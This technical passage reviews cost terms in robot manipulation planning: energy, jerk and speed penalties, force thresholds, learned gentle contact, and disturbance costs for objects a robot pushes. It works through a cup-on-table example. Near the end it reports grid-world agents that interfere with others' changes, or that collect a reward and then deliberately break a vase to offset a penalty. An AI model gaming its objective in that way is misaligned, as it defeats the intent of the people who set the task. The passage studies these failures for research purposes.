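The second stopping point shows that smoothness alone is the wrong measure. Both controllers stopped in the same time, but one timed its braking to the water's motion. Water in a container of this size swings a little over three times per second. A change in acceleration can damp or amplify that swing depending on when it comes, but the jerk penalty is the same either way.

Even a poor model of the load greatly reduced the water's tilt. When the researchers deliberately set the pendulum length 50% too long, the water tilted by 7.7° at a depth of 100 mm, which was over the limit but well below the 21.3° produced by the generic penalties in the same situation.

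There is less evidence for solid objects. Russell, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pack it in*, built a model-predictive controller for an arm that holds an item by suction and pushes it into a partly filled box. They penalized joint speed so that inertia would not shake the item loose, with weights that changed between the stages of the task. The item still came off in 5 of 40 trials on the real robot. They attribute this mainly to the item rotating at the suction tip when the robot used it to push other things aside. In two other versions of the system, one without the planner for where to put the item and one without the model of the other objects, it came off in 8 and 12 trials. Contact with other objects therefore seems to have mattered more than speed, but they did not test the system without the speed penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

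### The energy sum for the cup

For objects the robot doesn't carry, an energy penalty can make matters worse. In the cup scene, the work for the two paths is:

- Pushing the cup: 0.4 × 0.3 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.2 m ≈ 0.24 J
- Lifting the arm: 4 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.15 m ≈ 5.9 J

Lifting the arm takes 25 times as much energy as pushing, so a controller that minimises energy pushes the cup. If the penalty uses absolute work, lowering the arm on the far side also counts, which brings the total for the detour to about 11.8 J. Increasing the penalty's weight strengthens the preference for pushing.

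With the same friction and distance, the object in the way would have to weigh 7.5 kg before pushing it took as much energy as lifting the arm once. An energy penalty therefore protects heavy objects, which often need protection least, but gives almost none to cups, glasses and phones.

Without joint friction, a penalty on net mechanical work would favour going over the cup. The net work over the whole detour is close to zero because gravity returns the energy the motors put in, while pushing the cup uses 0.24 J that is not recovered. In a real arm, the extra joint friction on the longer path would probably cancel this small advantage. Counterbalancing could also favour the detour, because the motors would need less than 0.24 J to lift the arm if springs carried more than 96% of its weight.

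A penalty on squared effort also favors the push. Suppose for simplicity that effort is the square of the total force at the hand and that the motors support the full 4 kg throughout. Holding up the arm takes 39 N on either path. Pushing the cup adds 1.2 N sideways, which raises the squared force by about 0.1%. A detour that takes 10% longer raises the squared force summed over the motion by about 10%, before counting the force needed to accelerate the arm upwards.

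### A slower push is still a push

Speed and jerk penalties don't reward pushing the cup in this way, but they don't prevent it either. Neither the water experiment nor the packing experiment compared how many objects unrelated to the task the robot touched or moved with and without such a penalty.

Suppose the reach is 0.4 m, the cup stands halfway, and the hand follows the minimum-jerk formula, so it meets the cup at peak speed. Suppose also that the cup doesn't bounce off or tip over. If the reach takes one or two seconds, the hand slows down gently enough for the cup to stay against it, and the cup ends up 0.2 m from where it stood. If the reach takes half a second, the hand brakes harder than friction can slow the cup, so the cup slides ahead and stops about 0.32 m from where it stood. A slower reach reduces the force of the impact and prevents the extra slide, but once the reach is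 slow enough for the cup to stay against the hand, slowing it further doesn't change where the cup ends up.

A jerk penalty also increases the cost of the detour. For a fixed duration T, the smoothest rise to a height h at the midpoint and back adds 20,480 h²/T⁵ to the integrated squared jerk. With h = 0.15 m and T = 1 s, the total is 576, five times the 115 for the straight push. The two totals are equal if the detour takes 38% longer. Without a penalty on time, the objective may not discourage the longer duration, but it doesn't favor the detour either.

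Designers usually penalize time as well, though. A planner with only a speed penalty minimizes its cost by staying where it is. Zanella and colleagues similarly note that a robot could trivially satisfy safety standards by being off. If the terminal cost is too weak to make the robot move, designers can add a penalty on time, such as Destrade and colleagues' cost of 1 for every step before arrival.

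The time charge pulls against the speed penalty. Suppose the planner pays w_v times the squared speed plus w_t for each second, and it moves at a constant speed v along a path of length L. The motion takes L/v seconds, so the total is

L(w_v v + w_t/v)

The cost is lowest at v = √(w_t/w_v). With w_t = 1 and w_v = 4, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s. To halve that speed, the designer has to quadruple w_v. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so it is proportional to w_t/w_v, and doubling the weight on time, w_t, doubles the energy with which the hand hits the cup.

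At the best speed, the total cost is 2L√(w_v w_t), which is proportional to the path length L. The straight path is 0.4 m long. The detour goes up 0.15 m, across and down again, for a length of 0.7 m, so its cost is 75% higher. Changing either weight multiplies both costs by the same factor, so the straight path still has the lower cost. The same is true when a jerk penalty is combined with a time penalty. If the planner can choose the duration, the smooth detour has a cost about 31% higher than the straight push, whatever the weights.

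A slow push gives the controller more time to react. At 20 plans per second, the controller can replan 20 times between the first touch and the end of the push in a two-second reach, but only five times in a half-second reach. The extra plans protect the cup only if something in the cost or the state changes when the hand touches it. A hand pushing a 0.3 kg cup has almost the same speed and jerk as one moving through empty air.

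## Penalties and limits on contact force

A force sensor in the hand reads roughly zero when the hand moves through air. When the hand pushes the cup, the sensor reads about 1.2 N, the friction between cup and table. So a force penalty can at least reflect that the hand has touched something.

A penalty on all contact force would also discourage the robot from touching its target. Designers therefore often penalize only force above a threshold. This allows useful contact, but it also lets the arm push light objects around without penalty.

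### Reaching through clutter by touch

Jain, Killpack and colleagues (2013) built a controller around such a threshold in *Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing*. They wanted a robot to reach into bushes, rubble and full shelves, where there is often no path free of contact. They assume that "low contact forces are benign". A moderate push is unlikely to harm a bush, and they think even glassware on a shelf can withstand a light touch. They also think a robot rarely has to avoid an object altogether.

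The method needs a tactile skin, an array of small pads that each measure the force on them. It also needs soft joints, so a low-level controller pulls each joint towards a commanded angle as a spring would. An arm that meets an obstacle then lags behind its command instead of forcing its way through. The model-predictive controller adjusts these commanded angles 50 to 100 times a second. Its horizon is a single step, so the terminal cost and the running costs apply to the same step.

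Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Read the joint angles and the force at every contact.
2. Model each contact as a spring, which pushes back harder the further the arm moves into it.
3. Look for the change in commanded angles that brings the hand closest to a point a short way along the straight line to the goal, with a small penalty on sudden changes in joint torque.
4. Rule out any change that would move a joint past its range, push a contact above 5 N, or change a contact force too much in one step.
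5. If a contact is already above 5 N, rule out any further increase and add a cost term that favors reducing the force.

The 5 N threshold is a hard constraint on the plan. If the actual force exceeds it, a soft penalty replaces the constraint. Crossing a separate safety threshold stops the arm, and the run counts as a failure.

Contacts and joints both act as springs, so the prediction in step 2 has a simple form:

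θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (K + Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ)⁻¹ K Δφ

Here θ is the list of joint angles, Δφ is the change in the commanded angles, K contains the joint stiffnesses, and Cᵢ is the stiffness of contact i. The matrix Jᵢ converts joint motion into motion at contact i.

In one dimension, suppose the hand's spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and the contact has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. If the command moves 1 cm towards the obstacle, the hand moves 200/1,200 of that distance, or 1.7 mm, and the force rises by 1.7 N. If the contact force is already 4 N, the 5 N threshold limits the command step to 0.6 cm.

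The controller has to assume a stiffness for a new contact, and too high a value makes it push slowly. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, a real arm pushing into a pillow reached the goal sooner when the controller estimated stiffness during the push than when it used a fixed high value.

### What the tests measured

The largest test used a simulated three-joint arm moving in a plane among rigid cylinders, some fixed and others able to slide. The baseline controller had the same soft joints and headed for the goal in the same straight line, but used the skin only to stop when a contact force passed the safety threshold. The researchers also ran both controllers on a real arm with skin on its forearm, which reached into plastic leaves with wooden blocks hidden behind them.

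| Measure | With the 5 N threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2,420 reaches: success | 78.6% | 30.5% |
| Simulation: average maximum force | 13.3 N | 72.0 N |
| Simulation: average contact force | 5.9 N | 28.6 N |
| Foliage: goals reached | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Foliage: attempts above the 15 N safety limit | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The lower forces did not come mainly from slower motion, since the hand averaged 0.043 m/s in successful simulated runs, against 0.049 m/s for the baseline. The average maximum force was still more than twice the threshold. The model ignores the arm's momentum, and real forces sometimes exceeded the predicted limit.

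A controller that plans one step ahead also gets stuck behind obstacles. When the researchers let it pull out and retry up to five times, its success rate rose to 91.1%, close to the 98.2% they estimated as the best possible, and its average maximum force rose to 20.1 N.

In another 100 simulated scenes, Jain and colleagues tried five thresholds. The median contact force closely followed the threshold, with a correlation of at least 0.998, so a designer can control how hard the arm typically presses by changing the threshold. On a real arm with simulated skin, they marked a cylinder of space as fragile and set the threshold to 2 N inside it and 5 N outside. The arm pressed more lightly inside the cylinder and still reached its goal. However, someone had to specify where the fragile region was, and a generic penalty doesn't have that information.

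The comparison with the baseline does not show which part of the controller produced the improvement, because the baseline lacked the contact model, the threshold, the cap on sudden force changes, the term that reduces excessive forces and the handling of joint limits. A simple rule such as "back off when a pad reads more than 5 N" might have produced much of the improvement, but nobody tested one. The baseline's two results are also not independent, because its safety stop ends any run that hits the limit, and that run counts as a failure.

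The setup of one smaller test, on the real arm with simulated skin, favored the new controller, because the baseline started each of its five runs from a position where the new controller had already succeeded. The baseline reached three of the five goals.

The tests also did not measure how far the movable obstacles ended up from where they started.

### Objects that slide below the threshold

The movable cylinders in the simulation started to slide at about 2 N, so a 5 N threshold let the arm push them freely. This was deliberate, since pushing things aside was part of the method. When a robot reaches for a box behind a cup, the same freedom lets it push the cup, which is the side effect to be limited.

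The cup slides at about 1.2 N, and the force then stays there however far the cup moves. The spring model predicts that the force will keep rising, but the controller rebuilds the model from a fresh measurement in every cycle. Each time it measures 1.2 N, which leaves 3.8 N before the 5 N threshold. With the stiffnesses used above, this allows a command step of 2.3 cm per cycle. The cap on sudden force changes may slow the push but won't end it. Even if the model predicted the sliding perfectly, the threshold would still allow it, because the force stays below 5 N.

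With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a 5 N push moves anything lighter than about 1.3 kg, which includes most things on a kitchen table. Marking a cup as fragile and setting its threshold to 2 N would not help, because 2 N still moves anything lighter than about 0.5 kg.

A threshold of 1 N would keep this cup in place if the controller could hold the force that low. The hand would press lightly, stop, and have to find a way around the cup. But it would also stop at every stiff leaf and curtain. Tall objects need a lower threshold because they tip before they slide. For example, a 0.3 kg glass with a base 6 cm wide tips at about 0.74 N if the hand pushes it 12 cm above the table.

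Sensors also limit how low the threshold can go. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot hand for pulling objects out of a packed cabinet. The hand's tactile pads could distinguish a contact from noise at about 0.5 N, while the force estimated from the arm's joint torques had to change by about 3.3 N to be reliable. With the same friction coefficient, an object can slide without registering on the pads if it is under about 130 g, or in the joint torques if it is under about 840 g.

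### Impacts and blocked goals

A force threshold applies to contacts that already exist. If the arm hits something at high speed, the force may exceed the threshold before the controller runs its next cycle. Jain and colleagues accepted this limitation and moved the arm slowly.

In *Fast reaching in clutter while regulating forces using model predictive control*, Killpack and Kemp (2013) extended the method to several time steps and included the arm's dynamics (the effect of its mass and motion). They also limited joint speeds to reduce the force of unforeseen impacts. In simulation, the arm reached its goals up to twice as fast as before, with contact forces still near the chosen threshold.

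Limiting an arm's speed limits its contact force because the force needed to stop the arm depends on its momentum. If an arm that acts as a 4 kg mass hits something fixed and stops in 0.1 s, the average force is 40 N for every m/s of speed. Keeping that force at or below 5 N requires a speed of at most 0.125 m/s. A reach that passes the cup's position at 0.75 m/s would produce 30 N against a wall. A speed constraint applies before contact, whereas a limit on measured force takes effect only after contact begins.

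If the cost depends on the distance to a goal that the robot can't reach, a blocked arm may push harder and harder. Han, Iskandar and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Online Multi-Contact Feedback Model Predictive Control for Interactive Robotic Tasks*, using a seven-joint arm that followed a moving target past an obstacle. When the controller had no information about the contact, the force grew with the position error and reached 65.87 N. They then added a force cost at every predicted step and at the end of the horizon, with a limit of 15 N. The maximum force fell to 14.74 N, but the hand stayed further from its target.

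The robot had no tactile skin, so it estimated where and how hard it was being touched from torque sensors in its joints and a force sensor under its base. In simulation, the estimated force was off by an average of 0.01 N with one contact and 2.00 N with two, and the second error is larger than the force that moves the cup.

The limit can also differ between parts of the arm, so a designer can allow the force a task needs without allowing it everywhere. In another demonstration, the hand pressed on a surface with 20 N while the 15 N limit applied to the rest of the arm, and the controller kept to that limit when a person pushed against the arm.

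### Agents that learned to touch nothing

The controllers described so far predict forces with a model written by engineers. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, and a penalty on force is a negative reward. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a penalty can stop the program from learning anything useful.

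They penalized increases in force, not force itself. If f_t is the force at step t, the impact is

m_t = max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t)

Pressing on a heavy object with 20 N is fine under this definition, as long as the force builds up gradually. The penalty for an impact m at one sensor is

m · (1 − 1/(1 + e^{2(m − 2)}))

The penalty is close to zero for small impacts and close to m for large ones, and the change is centered on 2 N. The table shows the penalty for a finger that raises its force from 0 to 5 N in equal steps, at 20 steps per second.

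| Time to reach 5 N | Increase per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5 N | 4.99 |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 N | 3.66 |
| 0.25 s | 1 N | 0.60 |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 N | 0.24 |

The task was to press a block with more than 5 N, using a simulated robot hand with five fingers and 20 motors. Success earned a reward of 1. The total reward was about −4 for a sudden press, about +0.4 for a press over a quarter of a second, and 0 for never touching the block.

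Without the penalty, agents learned the task quickly but hit the block hard. With it, they learned not to touch the block. The penalty would lead an agent that already knew how to press gently to do so, but an untrained agent moves more or less at random and its first contacts tend to be hard, so it incurred the penalty before it ever found the reward.

Huang and colleagues fixed this with a curiosity reward. They trained five small networks to predict the penalty for a given state and action. When the agent made contact, it received a reward for errors in these predictions. The reward offset most of a small penalty but almost none of a large one, which encouraged the agent to explore by touching lightly rather than hitting.

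A more common kind of curiosity, which rewards surprising changes in the hand's overall state, worked less well. The agent explored unusual hand positions and rarely touched the block. In runs with no task, agents with this curiosity and no penalty had maximum impacts of 5 to 15 N per run. With the penalty, the maximum was 0 to 5 N for either kind of curiosity, but agents curious about the penalty made gentle contact more often.

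Agents trained with the task reward, the penalty and curiosity about the penalty learned to press the block as quickly as those trained without any penalty, and more gently. The researchers then used a fragile block that broke at any impact above 3 N. Breaking it ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed because they avoided the block after breaking it a few times. Only agents trained with all three terms learned both versions well in simulation, and on a real hand they learned the fragile version most consistently.

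A model-predictive controller can compute the cost of a gentle press before trying one, so it doesn't need to find a reward by chance. It can still get stuck in front of an object if the horizon is short, because the horizon then includes the force penalty but not the benefit of contact. The controller of Jain and colleagues avoids this for light contacts by not penalizing forces below a threshold.

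A penalty on increases in force is also small when the hand pushes the cup. If the force rises from 0 to 1.2 N in two equal steps, the total penalty is about 0.07. After that the force is constant, so the total is the same whether the hand pushes the cup 2 cm or 2 m.

### Force-aware learning in 2025 and 2026

Later work has found other ways around the no-contact problem. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026), robots learn in simulation to push fragile pegs into holes. A training signal based on contact teaches them when to control force, so they don't have to learn this from penalties. Another way is to start from a policy (a network that turns observations directly into actions) that can already make contact. In *PAC-ACT* (2026), a policy trained to copy demonstrations had a median peak force of 105.4 N, above the task's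 60 N safety threshold. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on excessive force, reduced the median to 20.74 N.

Many policies apply about the same force whatever they are touching. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) compares the forces of simulated grasps with the load that would damage each object. The policies closed the gripper almost fully on every object, so a grasp could succeed and still break the object. Halving the gripper's stiffness made some grasps safe, but only because closing the gripper fully now applied less force.

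Giving the policy the force limit as an input helps it adapt when the limit changes. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a policy with this input changed how hard it advanced when the limit changed. A policy without it had similar overall success but did not adapt enough to meet the tighter limits.

A robot can also apply too little force. Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026), in *Force2Act*, point out that policies trained on demonstrations reproduce the forces in those demonstrations and fail when a task needs more. Their policy plans force relative to what the robot currently measures, so the force increases with the load. The policy succeeded in 94.2% of attempts on average over four real tasks, while no earlier method they tested exceeded 27.5%. But raising force in response to resistance could worsen side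 effects unless the robot can tell its target from an obstacle.

In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate force from how a soft gripper bends in the camera image. Their planner samples several candidate actions, predicts the force of each and executes the one whose predicted force is closest to a target from the demonstrations. It picked berries and grasped empty cans without a force sensor.

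*TACTIC* (2026), by Madan, Xie and colleagues, is the closest successor to the controller of Jain and colleagues. It is a model-predictive controller whose world model, unlike V-JEPA 2's, learned from tactile readings as well as images, so it predicts which parts of the arm will be in contact. A formula based on the arm's geometry then helps estimate the forces. At every predicted step, the running cost is the latent distance from the goal plus a penalty on forces that are unsafe relative to a set limit.

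In a simulated maze of cylinders, where the arm often had to slide past obstacles, the controller succeeded in 87.2% of attempts and exceeded the force limit in an average of 39 time steps. DreamerV3, which also learns a world model, succeeded in 75.9% and exceeded the limit in 82.4 steps. Without tactile readings and a map of the distances between arm and objects, the controller's success rate fell to 63.5% and its steps over the limit rose to 84.4. The penalty reduces violations but does not rule them out, and the counts vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55.9 around the average of 39.

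In tests where a real robot arm had to roll a life-size manikin onto its side, the controller averaged 104.3 unsafe steps, and a human expert steering the same arm averaged 141.2. The human succeeded in all 20 attempts and the controller in 12, so the counts are hard to compare directly.

Researchers have also started to define gentleness more fully. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) proposes limits on the size of a force, how fast it changes and its impulse (force multiplied by time), with separate limits for fragile regions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), also a survey, describes evaluations that measure success and also apply a strict force threshold. All of these criteria apply to the force between robot and object, and none restricts where the object ends up.

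### Small and large contact areas

The damage a force does depends on the area it acts on, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 5 N spread over 50 cm² of forearm exerts a pressure of 1 kPa, about the same as a 10 cm layer of water. If a sharp corner concentrates the same 5 N on 1 mm², the pressure is 5,000 times higher and can dent or pierce a soft surface. This is one reason the pointed metal corner cut skin in the impact tests on pig feet at speeds where a blunter wedge did not.

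Jain and colleagues make the same point with a small branch and a patch of tall grass. A large total force may break the branch, but the grass spreads the same force over many leaves. Sensors in the joints can't always distinguish the two cases, because they measure only the combined effect of all contacts. They may also register nothing when the arm is wedged between two objects that push back equally from opposite sides, because the forces cancel.

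A tactile skin solves much of this by measuring each pad separately. On the real forearm, a pad covered 9 × 9 mm, so a limit of 5 N per pad amounts to an average pressure of about 62 kPa. This protects surfaces better than a limit on total force, which would allow the whole amount on a single sharp point. But the total can still be large, since a flat box resting against ten pads could receive 50 N, enough to slide about 13 kg. The skin also can't distinguish contacts by their shape within a pad, so a needle and a fingertip can produce the same reading.

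Brouwer and colleagues therefore used two limits, 26 N for the net force on the arm and 6 N for the largest force on any single pad. They set these limits from the forces they measured while driving the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box, three times each, until the cup cracked and the cardboard buckled or tore. A task failed if the corresponding impulse, over a reaction time of 0.8 s, was too large.

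They then trained four policies on the same 100 demonstrations of a person pulling a target out of a cabinet that held 25 to 28 other objects. The policies differed only in whether they received the pad readings, the net force, both or neither. Over 40 test scenes, the policy with both succeeded 80% more often than the one with neither. It failed to move away from an excessive force 22 times, compared with 412 times for the policy with neither.

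These limits are based on actual breakage, so they are better founded than a round number like 5 N, but they are far above the forces that move a cup. The robot had to push past other objects to bring out the target, and the test counted as a success if the robot did so in time without breaking anything, wherever those objects ended up.

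## Penalties on moving other objects

Once the state includes the cup's position and the model predicts how the cup moves, the designer can add a disturbance cost, which is a running cost on how far objects other than the target move. The straight path then has a higher cost because it pushes the cup, even if the push takes little force or energy.

### Grasping through clutter

Agboh and Dogar (2018), in *Real-Time Online Re-Planning for Grasping Under Clutter and Uncertainty*, built a controller of this kind for a gripper that has to reach one object in the middle of a crowded table. The gripper moves in a horizontal plane, so it can't lift over anything and often has to push other objects aside. It shouldn't push them off the table. The total cost is

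J = 10,000 c_g + Σ (0.1 c_a + 800 c_d + c_e)

| Term | Formula | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, c_g | d² + φ² | Distance d from gripper to target at the last step, and the angle φ by which the gripper points away from it |
| Acceleration, c_a | (u_t − u_{t−1})² | Changes in the commanded velocities |
| Disturbance, c_d | Σᵢ (xᵢ,t+1 − xᵢ,t)² | Movement of each other object i during the step |
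| Edge, c_e | Σᵢ exp(1000 dᵢ) | Movement dᵢ, in metres, of any object near or past the table edge |

The gripper moves about 4 cm in each one-second step, so pushing an object 0.2 m takes five steps and adds 800 × 5 × 0.04² = 6.4 to the cost. Stopping about 2.5 cm short of the target adds the same amount. Staying 24 cm away adds 576, so the planner will push many objects aside to reach the target.

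The edge term is zero for objects inside a safe zone in the middle of the table. Outside the zone, an object adds 2.7 to the term if it moves 1 mm in a step, and about 22,000 if it moves 1 cm. At the gripper's usual speed, the term works almost like a hard limit, but a very slow push towards the edge incurs only a small penalty.

Unlike the acceleration term, which is generic, the disturbance and edge terms require a physics model and a list of the objects on the table with each one's pose (position and orientation). Agboh and Dogar used the simulator MuJoCo, which requires every object's shape, mass and friction. On the real robot, they tracked markers on the objects with a motion-capture system, and they note that ordinary cameras can't track objects as well in clutter. A planner like V-JEPA 2's, whose state consists of camera features, has no list of objects and their poses.

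The experiments used 100 simulated scenes, each with 15 boxes and cylinders on a table 0.6 m square. Planning took place in one simulation and execution in another, to imitate a robot with an imperfect model. The planning simulation had random errors in the objects' positions, sizes, masses and friction, at four levels from none to high. A run succeeded if the gripper reached the target and nothing had fallen off the table.

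One planner checked the scene after every action and replanned when the objects had strayed from the prediction or the plan no longer reached the target. The other executed each plan to the end before checking the scene again. Both succeeded in every scene with no error or low error. As the errors grew, the first planner succeeded in 90% of scenes, while the second fell to 50%. In one example, a cylinder failed to slide out of the way as predicted. The second planner continued and toppled the target, while the first moved the gripper sideways and cleared the cylinder. The initial plan took 28 seconds to compute on average, and each update took 0.4 seconds. The pattern was similar in 40 runs on a real robot.

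Both planners used the same disturbance cost, so the experiment tests replanning and provides little evidence about that cost. Agboh and Dogar did not report how far the other objects moved. The total cost of the executed motion was lower with frequent replanning, but that total combines all four terms.

### How the squares add up

The disturbance term sums the squared movement in each step. If an object moves a distance D in n equal steps, the sum is D²/n. Moving the cup 0.2 m gives a sum of 0.04 in one step but 0.002 in 20 steps of 1 cm, although the cup ends up in the same place.

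For a steady push at speed v with steps of length Δt, the sum is D·v·Δt. The term is in effect a squared-speed penalty on the cup, so the planner can lower it by pushing more slowly, as it can with a squared-speed penalty on the arm. The term also depends on the controller's time step. If an engineer shortens the steps from one second to 0.05 seconds and keeps the same weight, the penalty for the same push falls to a twentieth of its previous value. Dividing each square by the step length removes this dependence, but slower pushes still get a smaller penalty.

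A designer can instead add up plain distances. *ClutterNav*, a method for clearing a pile of objects to get at a target, measures disturbance in roughly this way, according to *ClutterNav* (2025): it sums how far the objects moved between the start and end of an action. Another choice is to ignore the path and charge only for the net displacement at the end of the plan. The three forms give quite different costs:

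| Movement | Squared, per step (m²) | Distance, per step (m) | Net displacement at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, 0.2 m in 1 step | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cup, 0.2 m in 20 steps | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cup, 0.2 m away and back, 20 steps each way | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Four cups, 0.05 m each in 1 step | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under either per-step form, pushing the cup away and bringing it back incurs twice the penalty of the one-way push, although the cup ends where it started. A per-step penalty therefore favors leaving the cup where it was pushed. Under a net penalty, putting the cup back lowers the cost, provided the return fits within the horizon. The net penalty also does not count anything that happens in between, such as a drink spilling on the way. Squaring also makes the penalty for moving four cups a little a quarter of the penalty for moving one cup a lot, as the last row shows.

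The later paper *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution* (Agboh and Dogar, 2021) describes the disturbance term as penalizing displacement from the objects' initial positions, but its formula still compares each step with the one before. For the slow push, the description gives 0.04, which is 20 times the 0.002 given by the formula.

They also added a fixed penalty for every toppled object. With their weights, a toppled object adds 200 to the cost per step, the same as moving an object 45 cm in a single step. Without this term, tipping over a glass would add very little, since the glass barely changes position.

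### A test with and without the term

Choi, Li and Lyu (2026), in *Back to the Future*, ran the comparison that the earlier papers lack. In their simulated task, a robot has to pull an object it has already grasped out of a crowded cabinet. The shelf above is too low for the robot to lift the object over its neighbours, so the robot has to push through them. A learned model uses each object's shape, mass and pose to predict how a push travels from one object to the next.

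The planner looks 10 steps ahead, executes five, and uses the cost

J = 2.5 × (distance from the target to the opening) + Σᵢ (displacementᵢ + 0.172 tiltᵢ + 0.0172 yawᵢ)

The sum runs over the neighbours, and yaw is rotation about the vertical axis. All these quantities come from the last predicted state, so the term penalizes net change. The weights allow up to 2.5 cm of displacement, added over all the neighbours, for each 1 cm the target moves closer to the opening. In scenes with 20 objects, the researchers halved the disturbance weights, which raised that figure to 5 cm. The planner also rejects any plan in which a neighbour would end up more than 3 cm away or tilt by more than 15°.

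The comparison version kept these two limits and dropped the disturbance terms. Each setting had 10 scenes, and the hard ones contained more tall objects. A run failed if any neighbour toppled or fell out.

| Scene | Successes without the terms | With | Total displacement without (cm) | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objects, easy | 9 | 9 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| 5 objects, hard | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
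| 10 objects, easy | 9 | 9 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| 10 objects, hard | 10 | 10 | 28.4 | 33.3 |
| 20 objects, easy | 9 | 9 | 81.7 | 75.1 |
| 20 objects, hard | 8 | 10 | 84.0 | 71.2 |

The disturbance terms lowered displacement by 8% to 15% in five settings and raised it by 17% in the sixth. Each setting had 10 scenes, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Tilt was lower in four settings and higher in two.

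The effect may be small because the target has to push past its neighbours and the two limits already rule out the worst plans. A planner that kept 5 mm away from everything displaced the neighbours by only 4 to 13 cm in total but succeeded in one to five scenes out of 10. A disturbance cost could make more difference in the cup scene, where the hand can go over the top, but nobody seems to have measured it in that kind of scene.

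The researchers also added noise to the observed poses (2 cm in position and 13° in rotation) and used a second network to correct the model's predictions from these observations. Displacement was lower in all six settings when the planner included the disturbance terms, though only slightly in some. But in the scenes with 20 objects, the planner succeeded in 6 of 20 runs with the terms and in 14 of 20 without them. The researchers don't explain the drop. A plausible reason is that errors in the 20 predicted positions add up to a large predicted disturbance, most of which wouldn't occur, and this outweighs the progress term.

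### The baseline for a change

Every disturbance cost compares the objects with some reference, called the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate this choice from the choice of how to measure the difference. They worked on reinforcement learning agents, but the same choice arises in a planner's cost. They consider three baselines:

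- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in the last step only.

Agboh and Dogar's formula uses a fourth, the previous state. Suppose the measure is squared displacement, steps last 0.05 seconds and the cup stands on a table 0.75 m high. In the cup scene, the charges would be:

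| Baseline | Robot pushes the cup 0.2 m in 20 steps | Person moves the cup 0.2 m in 20 steps | Robot pushes the cup 0.2 m, over the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, summed over steps | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Starting state, at the end | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Inaction, at the end | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stepwise inaction, summed over steps | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

With a previous-state or starting-state baseline, the penalty also counts changes the person makes. A planner uses the cost only to rank candidate motions, so this matters only if some candidate can change the outcome. For example, if the model predicts that the person will take the cup and the robot can block the person's hand, doing so lowers the cost.

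Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and tested it in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Two of the three measures they tried led the agent to remove the dish when the baseline was the starting state, but the agent left it alone with either inaction baseline.

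Most physics models used for grasping don't predict people, so if a person moves the cup, the planner detects the change only when it next observes the scene. If the baseline is the previous state, the cup's new position becomes the reference and the planner adds no penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, every later plan has a penalty of 0.04 until the robot puts the cup back, whether or not the person wants it returned.

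A limit applied to each plan separately may not limit how far an object moves overall. In the clean 20-object scenes of Choi and colleagues, the average object ended up about 3.7 cm from where it started, although no accepted plan predicted a displacement of more than 3 cm. Prediction errors could explain some of this. Another possible explanation is that displacement was measured from the start of each plan, which would let an object move up to 3 cm more with each new plan.

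The inaction baseline has its own problem, because it can penalize a robot for completing its task. If the task is to catch a cup rolling off a table, the intact cup counts as a deviation, since it would have broken had the robot done nothing. The penalty continues for as long as the cup survives. In a second grid world, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline and most of the measures, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It disappeared with stepwise inaction, which penalizes each change only once.

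As the last column of the table shows, stepwise inaction adds no penalty for the cup's fall, because once the cup is over the edge, it falls whether or not the hand keeps moving. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by predicting two futures at each step, one after the agent's action and one after no action, and comparing them over time, so that the penalty for the push includes the fall.

A model-predictive controller can predict the results of inaction with fairly little computation. A controller with eight candidates and six steps runs its model 48 times per round. The full inaction baseline adds one six-step rollout, and plain stepwise inaction adds at most 48 steps. Comparing whole futures takes several times more computation. The model also has to predict what other people and machines would do, which is much harder than predicting how a cup would move.

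Inaction can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that in a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that compares its effects with that crash is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Measuring whether a change can be undone

Two states can also be compared by reachability instead of distance. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) as a number between 0 and 1 that is high when an agent in state x can get to state y quickly. If getting there takes N steps, R is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(x; y), where x is the current state and y is the baseline.

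With γ = 1, pushing the cup 0.2 m incurs no penalty because the robot could push it back, while knocking it off the table and breaking it incurs a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for the push is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26 if putting the cup back takes 30 steps.

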